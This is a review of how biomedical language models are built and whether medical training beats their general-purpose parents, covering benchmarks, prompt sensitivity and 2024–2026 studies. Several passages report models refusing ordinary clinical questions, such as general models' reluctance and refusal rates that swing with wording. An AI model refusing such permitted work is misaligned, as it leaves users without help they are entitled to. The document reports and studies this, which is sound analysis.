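# Biomedical and General-Purpose Language Models on Structured Reasoning Tasks

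## How biomedical language models are made and what structured reasoning asks of them

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time, and everyday chatbots are language models with further training. A biomedical language model, or medical model, has had extra training on medical or life-science text, exam questions or dialogues. Developers usually make one by taking a general-purpose model (one meant for all subjects), such as Meta's Llama or Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and training it further. The original model is called the medical model's parent. Hospitals have practical reasons to want medical models, since the big commercial models are expensive, closed and awkward to use with private patient records. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) describes a routine in which a better general-purpose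 model comes out and a medical version of it follows.

Structured reasoning tasks take more than recall, because a model has to work through detailed instructions, apply fixed criteria and justify each answer. On these tasks, biomedical training has so far usually made little difference to a given model, though it has sometimes done harm and in a minority of cases brought a real gain. Which available model does the task best is a separate question, and the answer is usually a large, recent general-purpose model. A medical model can improve on the model it was built from and still lose to one many times its size, and losing to GPT-4 does not mean that its medical training harmed it.

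### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining. Developers run an enormous body of text through a network and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, they minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

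Pretraining uses no human-labeled data. The model learns grammar, meaning and a great deal of factual knowledge by predicting text, as *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains in its review of the field. The resulting raw pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question instead of an answer.

Instruction tuning applies the same formula to different text. Developers collect prompts with the answers they want and train the model on these pairs, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *Med42-v2* (Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues, 2024) follows the common practice of counting the loss only over the answer tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than prompts. This stage teaches a model to treat a prompt as a request, answer in the form requested, and then stop. A model trained this way is called an instruct model.

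Preference training usually comes last. Developers gather several answers to the same prompt, mark which are better, and train the model to favour those. The older method trains a second model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model's own high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate scoring model. Christophe and colleagues chose DPO for their medical model Med42-v2 because they consider it more stable and easier to scale.

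Preference training mostly teaches a model how full an answer to give, when to refuse, and which of two acceptable answers a user would prefer. It matters in medicine because it often leaves general-purpose models reluctant to answer clinical questions, which Christophe and colleagues set out to undo. The stage doesn't have to involve anything medical, though. Med42-v2 was trained on preference data from general collections, and AI systems judged the answers.

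### Where the medicine comes in

Developers can add biomedical material at any of these points, and it makes a difference which one they pick.

Continued pretraining gives a model more practice at next-word prediction, with research articles in place of web pages. In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) trained raw Llama-2 models on a corpus of 48.1 billion tokens. It contained 5 million papers from PubMed and PubMed Central (the US government's index and archive of biomedical research), 16.1 million abstracts, some 46,000 clinical guidelines, and 1% general text. They included the general text to guard against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. The guidelines are the part of the corpus that most resembles applying fixed criteria to a case, and they supply about 0.2% of the training tokens. The developers' safety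 advisory says that Meditron was designed to encode medical knowledge but had not yet been adapted to deliver it appropriately or safely.

Developers can teach a model to follow instructions before or after training it on biomedical text. The developers of Me-LLaMA, another medical version of Llama 2, did it afterwards. They continued pretraining the base model on biomedical, clinical and general text in a ratio of 15:1:4, then made chat versions by instruction tuning, according to the model's description on PhysioNet, a repository for medical data and models. Two other teams used the opposite order. Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024), in *BioMistral*, started from Mistral 7B Instruct, which already followed instructions, and trained it on 3 billion tokens drawn mainly from PubMed Central. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BioMedGPT*, did the same to the chat version of Llama 2 with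 26 billion tokens from 4.2 million articles. Research articles contain almost no instructions to carry out and no replies to a user, so a model trained this way may know more medicine but be worse at following prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning on medical questions and dialogues takes less compute. *Collaboration among Multiple Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering* (2025) reports that the first Med42 was tuned on 411,064 medical samples and 295,649 general ones. *Med42* (2024), the developers' own paper, compares adjusting every parameter with using a parameter-efficient method such as LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

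Toma, Lawler and colleagues (2023) trained Clinical Camel on only one graphics processor, using a variant of LoRA. For training data, they had a "teacher" model rewrite 20,000 clinical articles as 100,000 dialogues, under rules that could include gathering more information before suggesting a diagnosis. They added general chatbot conversations and 4,000 exam questions, for which GPT-4 explained the correct answers. They hoped the dialogues would teach the model both knowledge and good conduct, but say they had not yet compared the method with others.

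What a model learns from fine-tuning depends on the input-output pairs it is trained on. Training on multiple-choice exam questions teaches it facts and the habit of answering with a letter, but gives it no practice at filling in a ten-field form from a case report.

Medical reinforcement learning is the newest training method. The model writes out its reasoning for a medical question and receives a reward when its final answer matches the answer key. This can teach it to work longer and more carefully toward an answer, but the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning steps or the format unless the developers score those too. None of the models in the table below has a documented stage of this kind. The closest are Med42-v2 and OpenBioLLM, which were trained with DPO.

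### The models that recur

Six families of open medical models turn up again and again in published comparisons. The table follows the list of ten models that Jeong and colleagues tested, with details from the developers. For OpenBioLLM, a product of Saama AI Labs, those details are thin. The two model cards, Hugging Face's *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 70B* and Hugging Face's *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, mention a custom medical instruction dataset without disclosing it. They also give different kinds of parent for the two sizes, so the 8B and 70B models are not the same experiment at two scales. ("B" stands for billions of parameters.)

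| Medical model | Size | Parent | Kind of parent | Added training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Instruct | Undisclosed medical instructions, then DPO |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 8B | Llama-3-8B | Raw pretrained | Undisclosed medical instructions, then DPO |
| BioMistral | 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Instruct | 3 billion tokens, mainly PubMed Central articles |
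| Meditron | 7B, 70B | Llama-2 | Raw pretrained | 48.1-billion-token corpus of papers, abstracts and guidelines, 1% general text |
| Med42-v1 | 70B | Llama-2-70B | Raw pretrained | 411,064 medical and 295,649 general samples |
| Med42-v2 | 8B, 70B | Llama-3-Instruct | Instruct | Medical questions, flashcards and dialogues, 26.5% general data, then DPO |
| ClinicalCamel | 70B | Llama-2-70B | Raw pretrained | General chats, 100,000 dialogues made from articles, 4,000 exam questions |
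| BioMedGPT-LM | 7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Instruct | 26 billion tokens from 4.2 million articles |

Biomedical models differ greatly in how much medical data they are trained on. The settings that Christophe and colleagues report imply that Med42-v2 was fine-tuned on about 1.4 billion tokens of clinical data, counting both passes. Meditron's corpus is more than thirty times as large. The term "medical model" therefore covers both a Llama trained further on a large body of medical research and a Llama fine-tuned briefly to answer medical questions.

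### What a structured reasoning task demands

Suppose a researcher gives a model a two-page discharge summary and nine criteria. For each criterion, the model must answer yes, no or unknown and copy out the sentence that supports the answer. It must return everything as a table with fixed column names. This is a structured reasoning task, which means the model must follow explicit steps or criteria, answer in a required form, and justify its answer with the evidence supplied.

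1. **Follow a multi-part instruction.** Nine criteria means nine answers, including the one with an exception in its second clause.
2. **Keep to the required form.** Often a program reads the output. If the answer sits somewhere in a friendly paragraph, the program may not find it, and a correct judgment then counts for nothing.
3. **Tie each answer to the evidence given.** "Diabetes: yes" needs support in this summary, and the general fact that many such patients have diabetes will not do.
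4. **Say "unknown" when the evidence is missing.** The summary may simply not mention smoking.

The last demand is hard to meet because a model that has absorbed a lot of medicine can always produce a plausible guess. Toma and colleagues print a clinical note that Clinical Camel wrote from a long consultation, and it correctly marks alcohol, occupation and physical examination as "Not mentioned". *Improving Clinical Note Generation from Complex Doctor-Patient Conversation* (2024) reports that another fine-tuned model, qCammel-13b, entered penicillin as an allergy 31.5% of the time before the researchers augmented its training data. It tended to do this when the dialogue mentioned no allergy. Although penicillin is a sensible guess about patients in general, entering it in a patient's record without evidence is a fabrication that could change a prescription.

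Recalling a fact requires almost none of this. For example, protamine is the drug that reverses heparin regardless of the patient, and a model can give that answer without consulting a document or filling in a form. Biomedical text is full of such facts, so training on more of it probably helps models recall them at least sometimes. Structured tasks also require facts (a model that does not connect metformin with diabetes will miss a clue), but a model can know all the relevant facts and still skip one of the criteria it was asked to check.

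### What the standard question sets measure

Most claims about medical models rest on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

- MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, often with a patient's history; they average 118 words.
- MedMCQA has more than 193,000 short questions from Indian medical entrance exams.
- PubMedQA gives the abstract of a research paper and a question about it, to which the answer is yes, no or maybe.
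- MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects, of which medical studies use a few, such as anatomy and medical genetics.

These are reasonable tests of medical knowledge, and the longer MedQA cases also require some reasoning, but the tests cover very little of the four demands. As Labrak and colleagues note, PubMedQA is the only test in their benchmark that supplies evidence in the prompt. Its "maybe" is also the closest any of the four tests comes to an "unknown" answer. The tests barely measure whether a model can give its answer in the required form. Labrak and colleagues restrict the model's vocabulary to the permitted choices and take the most likely one, and Jeong and colleagues do much the same in their prompting experiments. This keeps rambling answers from distorting a measurement of knowledge, but it also lets a model that has lost the ability to give a plain "B" when told to score as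 well as one that still can.

### Why biomedical pretraining won the first round

The belief that training on medical text makes a better medical model dates from around 2019 and 2020, when the models were encoders such as Google's BERT. An encoder turns each token in a passage into a vector and does not generate text. Researchers add a small output layer that converts the vectors into labels, then fine-tune the whole model separately for each task.

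To make BioBERT, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) continued BERT's pretraining on PubMed abstracts and full papers. They did this because BERT had been trained on Wikipedia and books, where names of genes and mutations rarely appear. They tested three tasks: named entity recognition (marking every disease, drug or gene in a text), relation extraction (for example, deciding whether a sentence links a gene to a disease) and question answering. BioBERT beat BERT on all nine entity recognition datasets. These were scored by F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names found. On the NCBI disease set, F1 rose from 85.6 to 89.7.

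Vocabulary accounted for part of the gap. BERT's tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, splits "tachyarrhythmias" into eight pieces. In *BioMegatron*, Shin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a tokeniser from PubMed that splits it into two. They found that vocabulary mattered most for entity recognition, more than model size. Their 345-million-parameter model with a biomedical vocabulary scored 92.9 at finding chemical names, against 91.3 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model with BERT's general vocabulary, though the larger model also started from a general-domain checkpoint, so the two differed in more than size and vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020) found that training from scratch on biomedical text worked better than continuing from a general model.

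So domain pretraining did win, and by margins worth having. But look at what the encoders had to do. Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-trained Language Model for Biomedical Question Answering*, entered BioBERT in BioASQ, a yearly biomedical question-answering challenge. For a question with a short factual answer, their output layer computes for each token $i$ of the passage the probability that the answer starts there,

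$$P_i^{\text{start}} = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S \cdot T_k}},$$

where $T_i$ is BioBERT's vector for the token and $S$ is a vector fitted to the task. A second vector finds the end in the same way. The system answers by pointing at a stretch of the passage. It cannot break the format, and it cannot bring in a fact from outside the passage. There is no instruction to misread, because yes/no questions get an output layer of their own. As for "unknown", the team left out of training the 28.2% of factual questions whose snippets held no answer. The engineers, in other words, had taken care of the four demands before the model was asked anything.

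The same paper also reports scores for BERT and BioBERT on the factual questions of an earlier BioASQ round. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which give full credit when the right answer tops the system's list, half when it comes second, and so on. BERT scored 28.8% and BioBERT 39.6%. Training BioBERT first on SQuAD, a large set of general questions about ordinary passages, raised its score to 48.4%. This practice on general questions added nearly as much as the biomedical pretraining had.

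Shin and colleagues concluded that there is probably no "master model" that does everything as well as a targeted one. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) applied the targeted approach to a generative model in *BioMedLM*. BioMedLM has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on PubMed text. After fine-tuning, it outperformed GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size, on three biomedical question sets. For most of its exam results, however, the team added a classifier that scored each option, so the model did not have to generate an answer.

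### What changed with promptable models

The user of a promptable model describes the task in words and the model writes the answer, so the prompt has to specify everything that engineers used to build into a separate output layer for each task. Whether the output has the right columns depends on how well the model follows instructions. Models learn to do this through instruction tuning, which BioBERT didn't go through or need.

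The knowledge gap has narrowed as well. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, but GPT-Neo's pretraining data already included PubMed. Developers of later general-purpose models seldom disclose their training data, and Jeong and colleagues point out that it may include the same articles that medical developers then add. Training on an article again helps less than the first time. The original reasons to expect a gain from biomedical training are therefore weaker, and there is a new risk that further training can disrupt the parent model's existing ability to follow instructions.

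### Why the comparison has to be with the parent

Measuring the effect of biomedical training requires comparing a medical model with its parent, the model it was trained from. The two form a matched pair, equal in size and architecture, so the added training is the main difference between them. The Clinical Camel paper compares its model with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 but leaves out its parent, Llama 2. The OpenBioLLM model cards also leave out the parent, Llama 3.

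Med42 shows how misleading it can be to compare medical models built on different base models. Christophe and colleagues report that the old 70B Med42, built on Llama 2, averages 68.0 across seven tests, while the new one, built on Llama 3, averages 79.5. Most of that improvement came from the newer base model rather than better medical training, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had no medical training stage, averages 77.7 in the same table.

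Jeong and colleagues found other faults in the earlier literature. The Meditron team, for example, fine-tuned their model on MedMCQA but compared it with ClinicalCamel, which they had only prompted. Many studies used one fixed prompt for every model, although scores vary with a prompt's wording and layout, and a prompt tuned for the new model rarely suits the others. None of the medical-model papers they reviewed tested whether the gains were statistically significant. When Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately and tested for significance, most of the medical models did not consistently outperform their base models.

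Even a matched pair needs careful interpretation, so the table marks the kind of parent. OpenBioLLM-8B started from a raw model and received medical content, instruction tuning and preference training. If it beats raw Llama-3-8B at filling in a form, the medical content may have contributed nothing to the gain. BioMistral and Med42-v2 started from instruct models, which can already follow prompts, so comparing them with their parents is a fairer test of what the medical stage added or took away. Training on exam questions also complicates comparisons. Jeong and colleagues left the Med42 models out of their discussion of medical knowledge questions because those models had been trained on the training portions of the standard question sets.

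Comparing a matched pair also doesn't show which model to use. In the table from Christophe and colleagues, Med42 built on Llama-3.1-70B averages 81.2 and its parent 80.5, a gain of 0.7 points from medical training, part of which may be exam practice. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is larger and had no medical stage, averages 82.6, so someone choosing a model for these questions would take it if they had the hardware to run it.

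## Ten medical models tested against their own parent models

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested seven medical language models against their parent models on exam-style questions. Only one, BioMistral, consistently beat its parent. The longer 2025 version added the three Med42 models, tests built on clinical notes, and a comparison after both models in each pair were trained further on the task itself. The overall result barely changed, and a fair number of the medical models did worse than their parents.

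### How the comparison works

The paper reports 22 text datasets but lists only 21. Thirteen test medical knowledge: MedQA in four-option and five-option versions, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, and nine subjects from MMLU. The other eight use clinical notes, the records doctors write about their patients. MedNLI pairs a passage from a note with a statement, and the model decides whether the statement follows from the note, contradicts it, or does neither. EHRNoteQA contains multiple-choice questions about a patient's notes. In four datasets from i2b2, a 2008 research challenge, the model reads a whole note and decides whether the patient has one particular condition (asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity). In CASI and MIMIC-III, the model identifies what an abbreviation means in context.

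The notes matter because medical models learn mostly from journal articles, which are very different from hospital notes, with their shorthand and broken grammar. The i2b2 questions are also the closest to a structured reasoning task, since the model applies one criterion to one patient's record. However, the model only has to answer yes or no, without pointing to the evidence.

The team chose a separate prompt for each model. They wrote a small grammar that generates prompts with the same meaning but different typography, varying the headings over the question and the options, the capitalization, the punctuation, and the style of the option letters, such as (A) or [A]. They sampled ten formats from this grammar and added one of their own. For three-shot prompting, where the prompt includes three solved examples, they also drew ten different sets of examples, which made (10 + 1) × 10 = 110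 combinations. For each model, they kept the combination that scored best on up to 500 validation questions, which were not used in the final test. Zero-shot prompts have no examples, so the search covered only the 11 formats. Where developers had published a complete recommended format, as BioMistral's had, the team kept it and searched only over the examples.

The search selected different prompt formats for different models. On MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, with identically worded instructions, it selected headings in double asterisks followed by an equals sign for ClinicalCamel, and headings with three hash marks and a colon for its parent, Llama-2-70B.

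The models answer by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. A program then compares the output with the correct option, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. An output that matches more than one option counts as wrong, even if one of them is correct, because copying out the whole list doesn't answer the question.

To compare a pair, the team computes what they call relative accuracy. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, it is

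$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{medical}}(x) = y] - \mathbb{1}[f_{\text{general}}(x) = y]\big],$$

where $f_{\text{medical}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{general}}(x)$ are the two models' answers and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Each question therefore contributes +1 if only the medical model gets it right, −1 if only the parent does, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average is the difference between the two accuracies.

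Some of that difference may be luck, so the team uses a bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the test set, putting each one back, until they have a new set of the original size, and then recompute the relative accuracy. They do this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. The medical model wins if the whole interval is above zero, loses if the whole interval is below zero, and ties if the interval includes zero.

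In an invented example, a medical model answers 78 of the 100 test questions in MMLU's medical genetics set correctly, and its parent answers 74. Only the medical model is right on 12 questions, and only the parent is right on 8. The medical model leads by 4 points, but the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +13 points, so the result is a tie. If the same proportions held on MedMCQA's 4,183 test questions, the interval would run from about 2.7 to 5.3 points, and the same lead would be a win.

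So a tie means only that the test couldn't distinguish the two models; they may still differ. A tie on a small test is quite weak evidence that they are equal, and nine of the 13 knowledge sets have between 100 and 310 questions.

### What the models scored with prompting alone

The table gives the medical models' results as percentages of all comparisons, where one comparison is one pair of models on one dataset. For the last column, the program made every model choose an option letter.

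| Questions | Prompt | Comparisons | Win / tie / loss, free answer | Win / tie / loss, letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style | Zero-shot | 89 | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 16.9 / 68.5 / 14.6 |
| Exam-style | Three-shot | 89 | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 11.2 / 74.2 / 14.6 |
| Clinical notes | Zero-shot | 75 | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 34.7 / 37.3 / 28.0 |
| Clinical notes | Three-shot | 30 | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7 | 33.3 / 23.3 / 43.3 |

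The exam-style rows exclude the Med42 models, whose training data included these question sets, and ClinicalCamel's MedQA results, for the same reason. With free answers and no examples, the remaining seven models won 8 comparisons, tied 50 and lost 31. If medical training made no difference, about one 95% interval in twenty would still exclude zero, giving roughly two wins and two losses here. The models had somewhat more wins than that and far more losses.

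However, two small models built on Llama 2, BioMedGPT-LM and Meditron-7B, account for 22 of the 34 losses in the three-shot tests. The 38.2% loss rate therefore mostly reflects their results, rather than the general chance that a medical model will be worse than its parent.

BioMistral is the exception on exam questions, as the only model to come out ahead of its parent both with and without examples. It won on four of the 13 sets without examples and on six with them, and it never lost. Both BioMistral and its parent score rather poorly in absolute terms, though, and the advantage didn't carry over to clinical notes, where BioMistral lost on four of eight sets without examples and on two of three with them.

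Results on clinical notes vary much more from model to model. Without examples in the prompt, Med42-v1 beat its parent on six of the eight sets and ClinicalCamel did so on seven, and neither lost on any. On the i2b2 questions they led by around 20 points or more, a very large margin for this literature. Both models were built from the base Llama-2-70B, and their additional training included conversations. Jeong and colleagues warn that these zero-shot gains may overstate the effect of the medical training, because the parent may simply have failed to give a relevant answer.

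The three-shot tests help check this, since solved examples show even a raw model what an answer looks like. Three full notes don't fit in most of these models' prompts, so only MedNLI and the two abbreviation sets remain. ClinicalCamel beat its parent on at least two of these three sets without examples, but with examples it won on none and lost on two. This suggests that it had led because its parent needed to be shown the form of the answer, not because it understood medicine better. Med42-v1 still won on two of the three with examples, so its parent's lack of instruction tuning probably doesn't explain all of its lead.

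Med42-v2-8B is a clearer exception because its parent could already follow instructions. Without examples, it beat its parent on three of eight note sets and lost on one. With examples, it won on two of three. The larger Med42-v2-70B had similar medical training but benefited little, possibly because its bigger parent had less left to learn. It won on one set and lost on two without examples, and won on none and lost on two with them.

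The 56.7% loss rate in the last row, the paper's most striking number and one that appears in its abstract, comes from ten models on three datasets, two of which are about abbreviations. The three test sets are large, from 1,422 to 3,458 questions, so even small differences count as wins or losses and few comparisons end in a tie. The result is good evidence that these models didn't get better at reading short extracts from notes, but much weaker evidence about how they handle whole records.

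### Separating knowledge from format

A model can lose a comparison because it doesn't know the answer or because it doesn't give the answer in a form that the program accepts. The last column of the table helps to tell these apart. It uses constrained decoding, the method from the previous section that takes the most probable of the permitted answers:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A, B, C, D\}} p(a \mid x).$$

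If a medical model does well only when its answers are constrained, it has much of the knowledge needed but fails to express it in free answers.

BioMedGPT-LM on clinical notes is the clearest case. With free answers and no examples, it lost to its parent on all eight sets, often because it refused to answer or produced irrelevant text. With constrained decoding, the same model won on four, tied on one and lost on three. Jeong and colleagues attribute part of the original failure to its developers not publishing a recommended prompt for questions of this kind. But the parent is a chat model, so further training on research articles seems to have damaged a skill the parent already had.

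Meditron-7B showed the same pattern on exam questions. In the three-shot tests, it lost to its parent on ten of 13 sets with free answers and on none with constrained decoding. Across all seven models, constrained decoding reduced three-shot losses on exam questions from 34 to 13, compared with ten wins. The medical models and their parents were therefore about level on medical knowledge alone, and more than half of the losses came from how the models gave their answers.

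BioMistral's three-shot wins on exam questions drop from six to one when every model has to pick a letter. Its recommended prompt ends with an opening bracket, which nearly forces the next token to be a letter and may have given it an edge in the free-answer test. Its four zero-shot wins remain under this constraint, so it does seem to have gained some knowledge.

Format doesn't explain everything. On clinical notes without examples, BioMistral lost to its parent on seven of eight sets under constrained decoding, up from four without it, so badly formatted output can't account for those losses. Constrained decoding also doesn't remove the advantage that a model trained on instructions has over a raw parent. ClinicalCamel still won on seven of eight note sets when both models had to choose a letter, and a raw model forced to produce a letter may still not process the prompt as a question.

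Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, applied the same technique to MedGemma, Google's medical version of its Gemma models. The 4-billion-parameter version answered 47.6% of MedMCQA questions correctly when they asked for the answer directly, and 51.8% when they took the answer from the letter probabilities. The score fell to 41.9% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 35.7% when they instead added three solved examples to the direct prompt. When they shuffled the options, the model changed its answer 59.1% of the time. They tested no parent model, so these results can't establish whether the medical training caused any of these effects. They do show that a recent medical model's written answers can still be less accurate than the answers read from its probabilities.

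For structured reasoning tasks, the free-answer results are the more relevant ones, because the model has to write out a whole form itself.

### How a looser method reverses the verdict

Jeong and colleagues tested one explanation for why so many papers reported that medical models beat their parents, when most of these models don't. Using the same models and questions, they removed their own safeguards by choosing the prompt that suited the medical model, using it for the parent too, and declaring whichever model had the higher raw score the winner. The medical models' zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on exam-style questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes.

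Some of that jump comes from removing ties. Without ties, two equally good models would each win about half the time, so the fair comparison for 74.2% is 50%, and 60.0% on clinical notes looks much less impressive. The prompt also matters. When the team kept the statistical test and changed only the prompt, ClinicalCamel's three-shot win rate on exam questions rose from 0% to 54.5%, and its loss rate fell from 36.4% to 0%. The medical training appears either harmful or very effective, depending only on whether Llama-2-70B got a prompt that suited it.

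Counting every small deficit as a defeat would make ClinicalCamel and OpenBioLLM-8B look worse than they are. In the three-shot exam tests, each tied with its parent model on more than 60% of the sets.

The team concedes that choosing a prompt with the help of 500 labelled questions isn't really zero-shot prompting. A hospital with no labelled questions would probably use whatever format the model card suggests, and it might see a different gap between the two models. Part of that gap would come from the prompt, so it couldn't all be attributed to the medical training.

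Newer models still have this problem. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) reports that MedGemma's accuracy on a question about pneumonia in medical images rose from 56% to 75% when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. Refusals by the general-purpose Gemma rose from 1% to 84% between two wordings of the question. With swings this large, comparing the two models on a single prompt can give almost any result.

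### What happens after training on the task

Most hospitals with a few hundred labelled examples of their task would train a model further before using it, so Jeong and colleagues also tested whether medical models are better starting points for that training. They fine-tuned both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions using LoRA, the method from the previous section that trains a small set of added parameters. They tried 15 combinations of settings for each model and kept the one that did best on the validation questions.

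On knowledge questions, the medical models now won 53.8% of comparisons, tied the rest and lost none. Even BioMedGPT-LM, which had done badly with prompting, won on three of its four sets. So the models had learned something useful from the research articles, and a little training on exam questions was enough to let them use it.

But the gain was small, averaging 1.6 points of accuracy. It counts as a win because this round had to leave out the MMLU subjects, which have only five training questions each, and most of the remaining test sets are large enough to detect a small difference. The two OpenBioLLM models, built on the newer Llama 3, also tended to win less often than the models built on Llama 2. This would be expected if better general-purpose models already contain more medical knowledge, though two models are too few to be sure.

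On clinical notes the advantage vanished, and the medical models tied in 90.7% of comparisons, won 6.7% and lost 2.7%. Small test sets can't be the main reason for the ties. Only seven of the 75 comparisons had a winner, so at least 23 of the 30 on the three large sets were ties. ClinicalCamel and Med42-v1 had been far ahead of Llama-2-70B without examples, but they tied with it on all eight sets once it had been given a few hundred notes with the right answers.

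The two medical vision-language models in the study, which take images as well as text, tied with their parent models in 75.0% of zero-shot and 81.3% of three-shot comparisons. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), which tested models on questions from the Korean licensing exam, likewise found that medical training did not consistently improve visual reasoning.

### What the tests leave out

Every question in the study has a fixed set of answers, and the team didn't score justifications. A model that says "yes" to diabetes because the note mentions metformin gets the same mark as one that guesses "yes". The team kept only notes of up to 3,000 tokens from EHRNoteQA and i2b2, so the study doesn't test whether a model can find one sentence in a long record. They also didn't try full-parameter fine-tuning, which can work better than LoRA.

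Jeong and colleagues accept that medical models might do better on open-ended work such as answering patients' questions or writing discharge instructions. Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025), in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, suspect the reverse, noting that earlier favorable results for biomedical training came mainly from multiple-choice tests, which may not reflect performance in clinical use. The constrained decoding results somewhat support the second view, since the medical models did relatively better when they had less to write.

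All ten models date from 2023 and 2024. Several newer medical models use reinforcement learning or far better parent models, so the results for Meditron may not apply to them.

### Pairs from 2025 and 2026

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rebuttal. It tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and concluded that medical fine-tuning is worthwhile. Its "win rate" is a weighted average of how often a model beats the other models tested, so it differs from the win rate in the table above. On the benchmarks with checkable answers, the MedGemma models scored between 0.04 and 0.06 higher than their parent Gemma models.

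Their other pairs are less convincing. In the paper's text, AntAngelMed, a 100-billion-parameter medical model, scores 0.552 against its parent's 0.517, but in a table in the same paper the scores are 0.489 and 0.487, which is almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 beat its parent, but Warner and colleagues note that it is a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), while the parent is an ordinary instruct model. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its parent on checkable answers, at 0.598 against 0.603, and clearly above it on open-ended ones.

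In early trials of *Medmarks*, Warner's team noticed that small models and medically fine-tuned models were more likely to ignore format instructions while choosing the right option. The team then wrote a more forgiving grader that accepts the letter, the text of the answer, or both. This is sensible for measuring how much medicine a model has learned, but it also means that a medical model receives little penalty for ignoring format instructions, which would hurt its score on a structured task.

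*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 13 medical models of under 10 billion parameters with their parents, first on eight existing question sets and then on a new test from hospital records. On the existing sets, 12 of the 13 had a higher average than their parents. The exception was ClinicalGPT-R1, whose published weights seem to have been faulty. These results are much better than those of the older models, but the paper compares raw averages under one protocol without choosing a prompt for each model, a method that had made the older models look better than they were. It also notes that the training data for such models comes largely from exams or synthetic questions, so they have been trained on similar questions.

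The new test, MR-Bench, uses 1,000 hospital admissions. The model receives a patient's diagnoses and history and has to pick the missing medication, or the procedures the patient underwent, from eight options, several of which may be correct. Some of the wrong medications are known to interact badly with the right one. All nine medical models built on Llama 3 or 3.1 outscored their parents, several of them by more than ten points. Of the three built on Qwen2.5-7B, one gained less than a point and two fell. MedGemma-4B, which had gained 13.5 points on MedQA, dropped from its parent's 37.1% to 26.9%.

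HuatuoGPT-o1 uses the same medical training recipe on a weak parent and a stronger one, which allows an unusually clean comparison. The recipe raised Llama-3.1-8B by 8.8 percentage points, from 28.5% to 37.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.6, from 40.4% to 41.0%. Part of the gain on Llama may have little to do with medicine, since a model can score badly on questions with several correct options because it mishandles the answer format.

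A parent can also be weak because it was trained on little medical text in a particular language. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, continued the pretraining of three instruct models on German medical web pages and tested them on German exam questions. Mistral-7B gained 6.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.8, both well beyond the standard errors of about 1.7. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, gained only 1.6 points, about the size of its standard error. The training also weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, and the team had to blend each model with its parent to restore part of it.

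In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, the same group (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) followed eight Qwen models through this kind of training, saving 18 checkpoints of each. GPT-5-mini compared each checkpoint's written answers with the parent's, and the group also tracked exam accuracy. The judge's preference for the trained models reached 90% of its eventual rise after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. Scores for helpfulness and clarity levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving to the end, so for a while the models sounded more medically knowledgeable than they were. With so few models, the difference in speed falls just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.06$).

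Doll and colleagues also scored the models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. HealthBench is closer to a structured test than an exam is, because each answer has to satisfy a list of specific points. Only two of the eight models scored higher than their parents. These two also had the clearest gains in exam accuracy, which suggests that the criteria rewarded medical content more than medical style.

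Two further comparisons give the models source documents. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tests critical appraisal of research articles, with the full text in the prompt. It compares medical models with their parents using McNemar's test, which counts the questions that only one of the two models gets right. Most of the gaps weren't significant, and the only clear one was between Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B. *MedMeta* (2026) has models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher than Gemma's when the models relied on memory, but neither the AI judges nor human experts found a significant difference when the models received source material.

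## Clinical tasks the models had not been trained on

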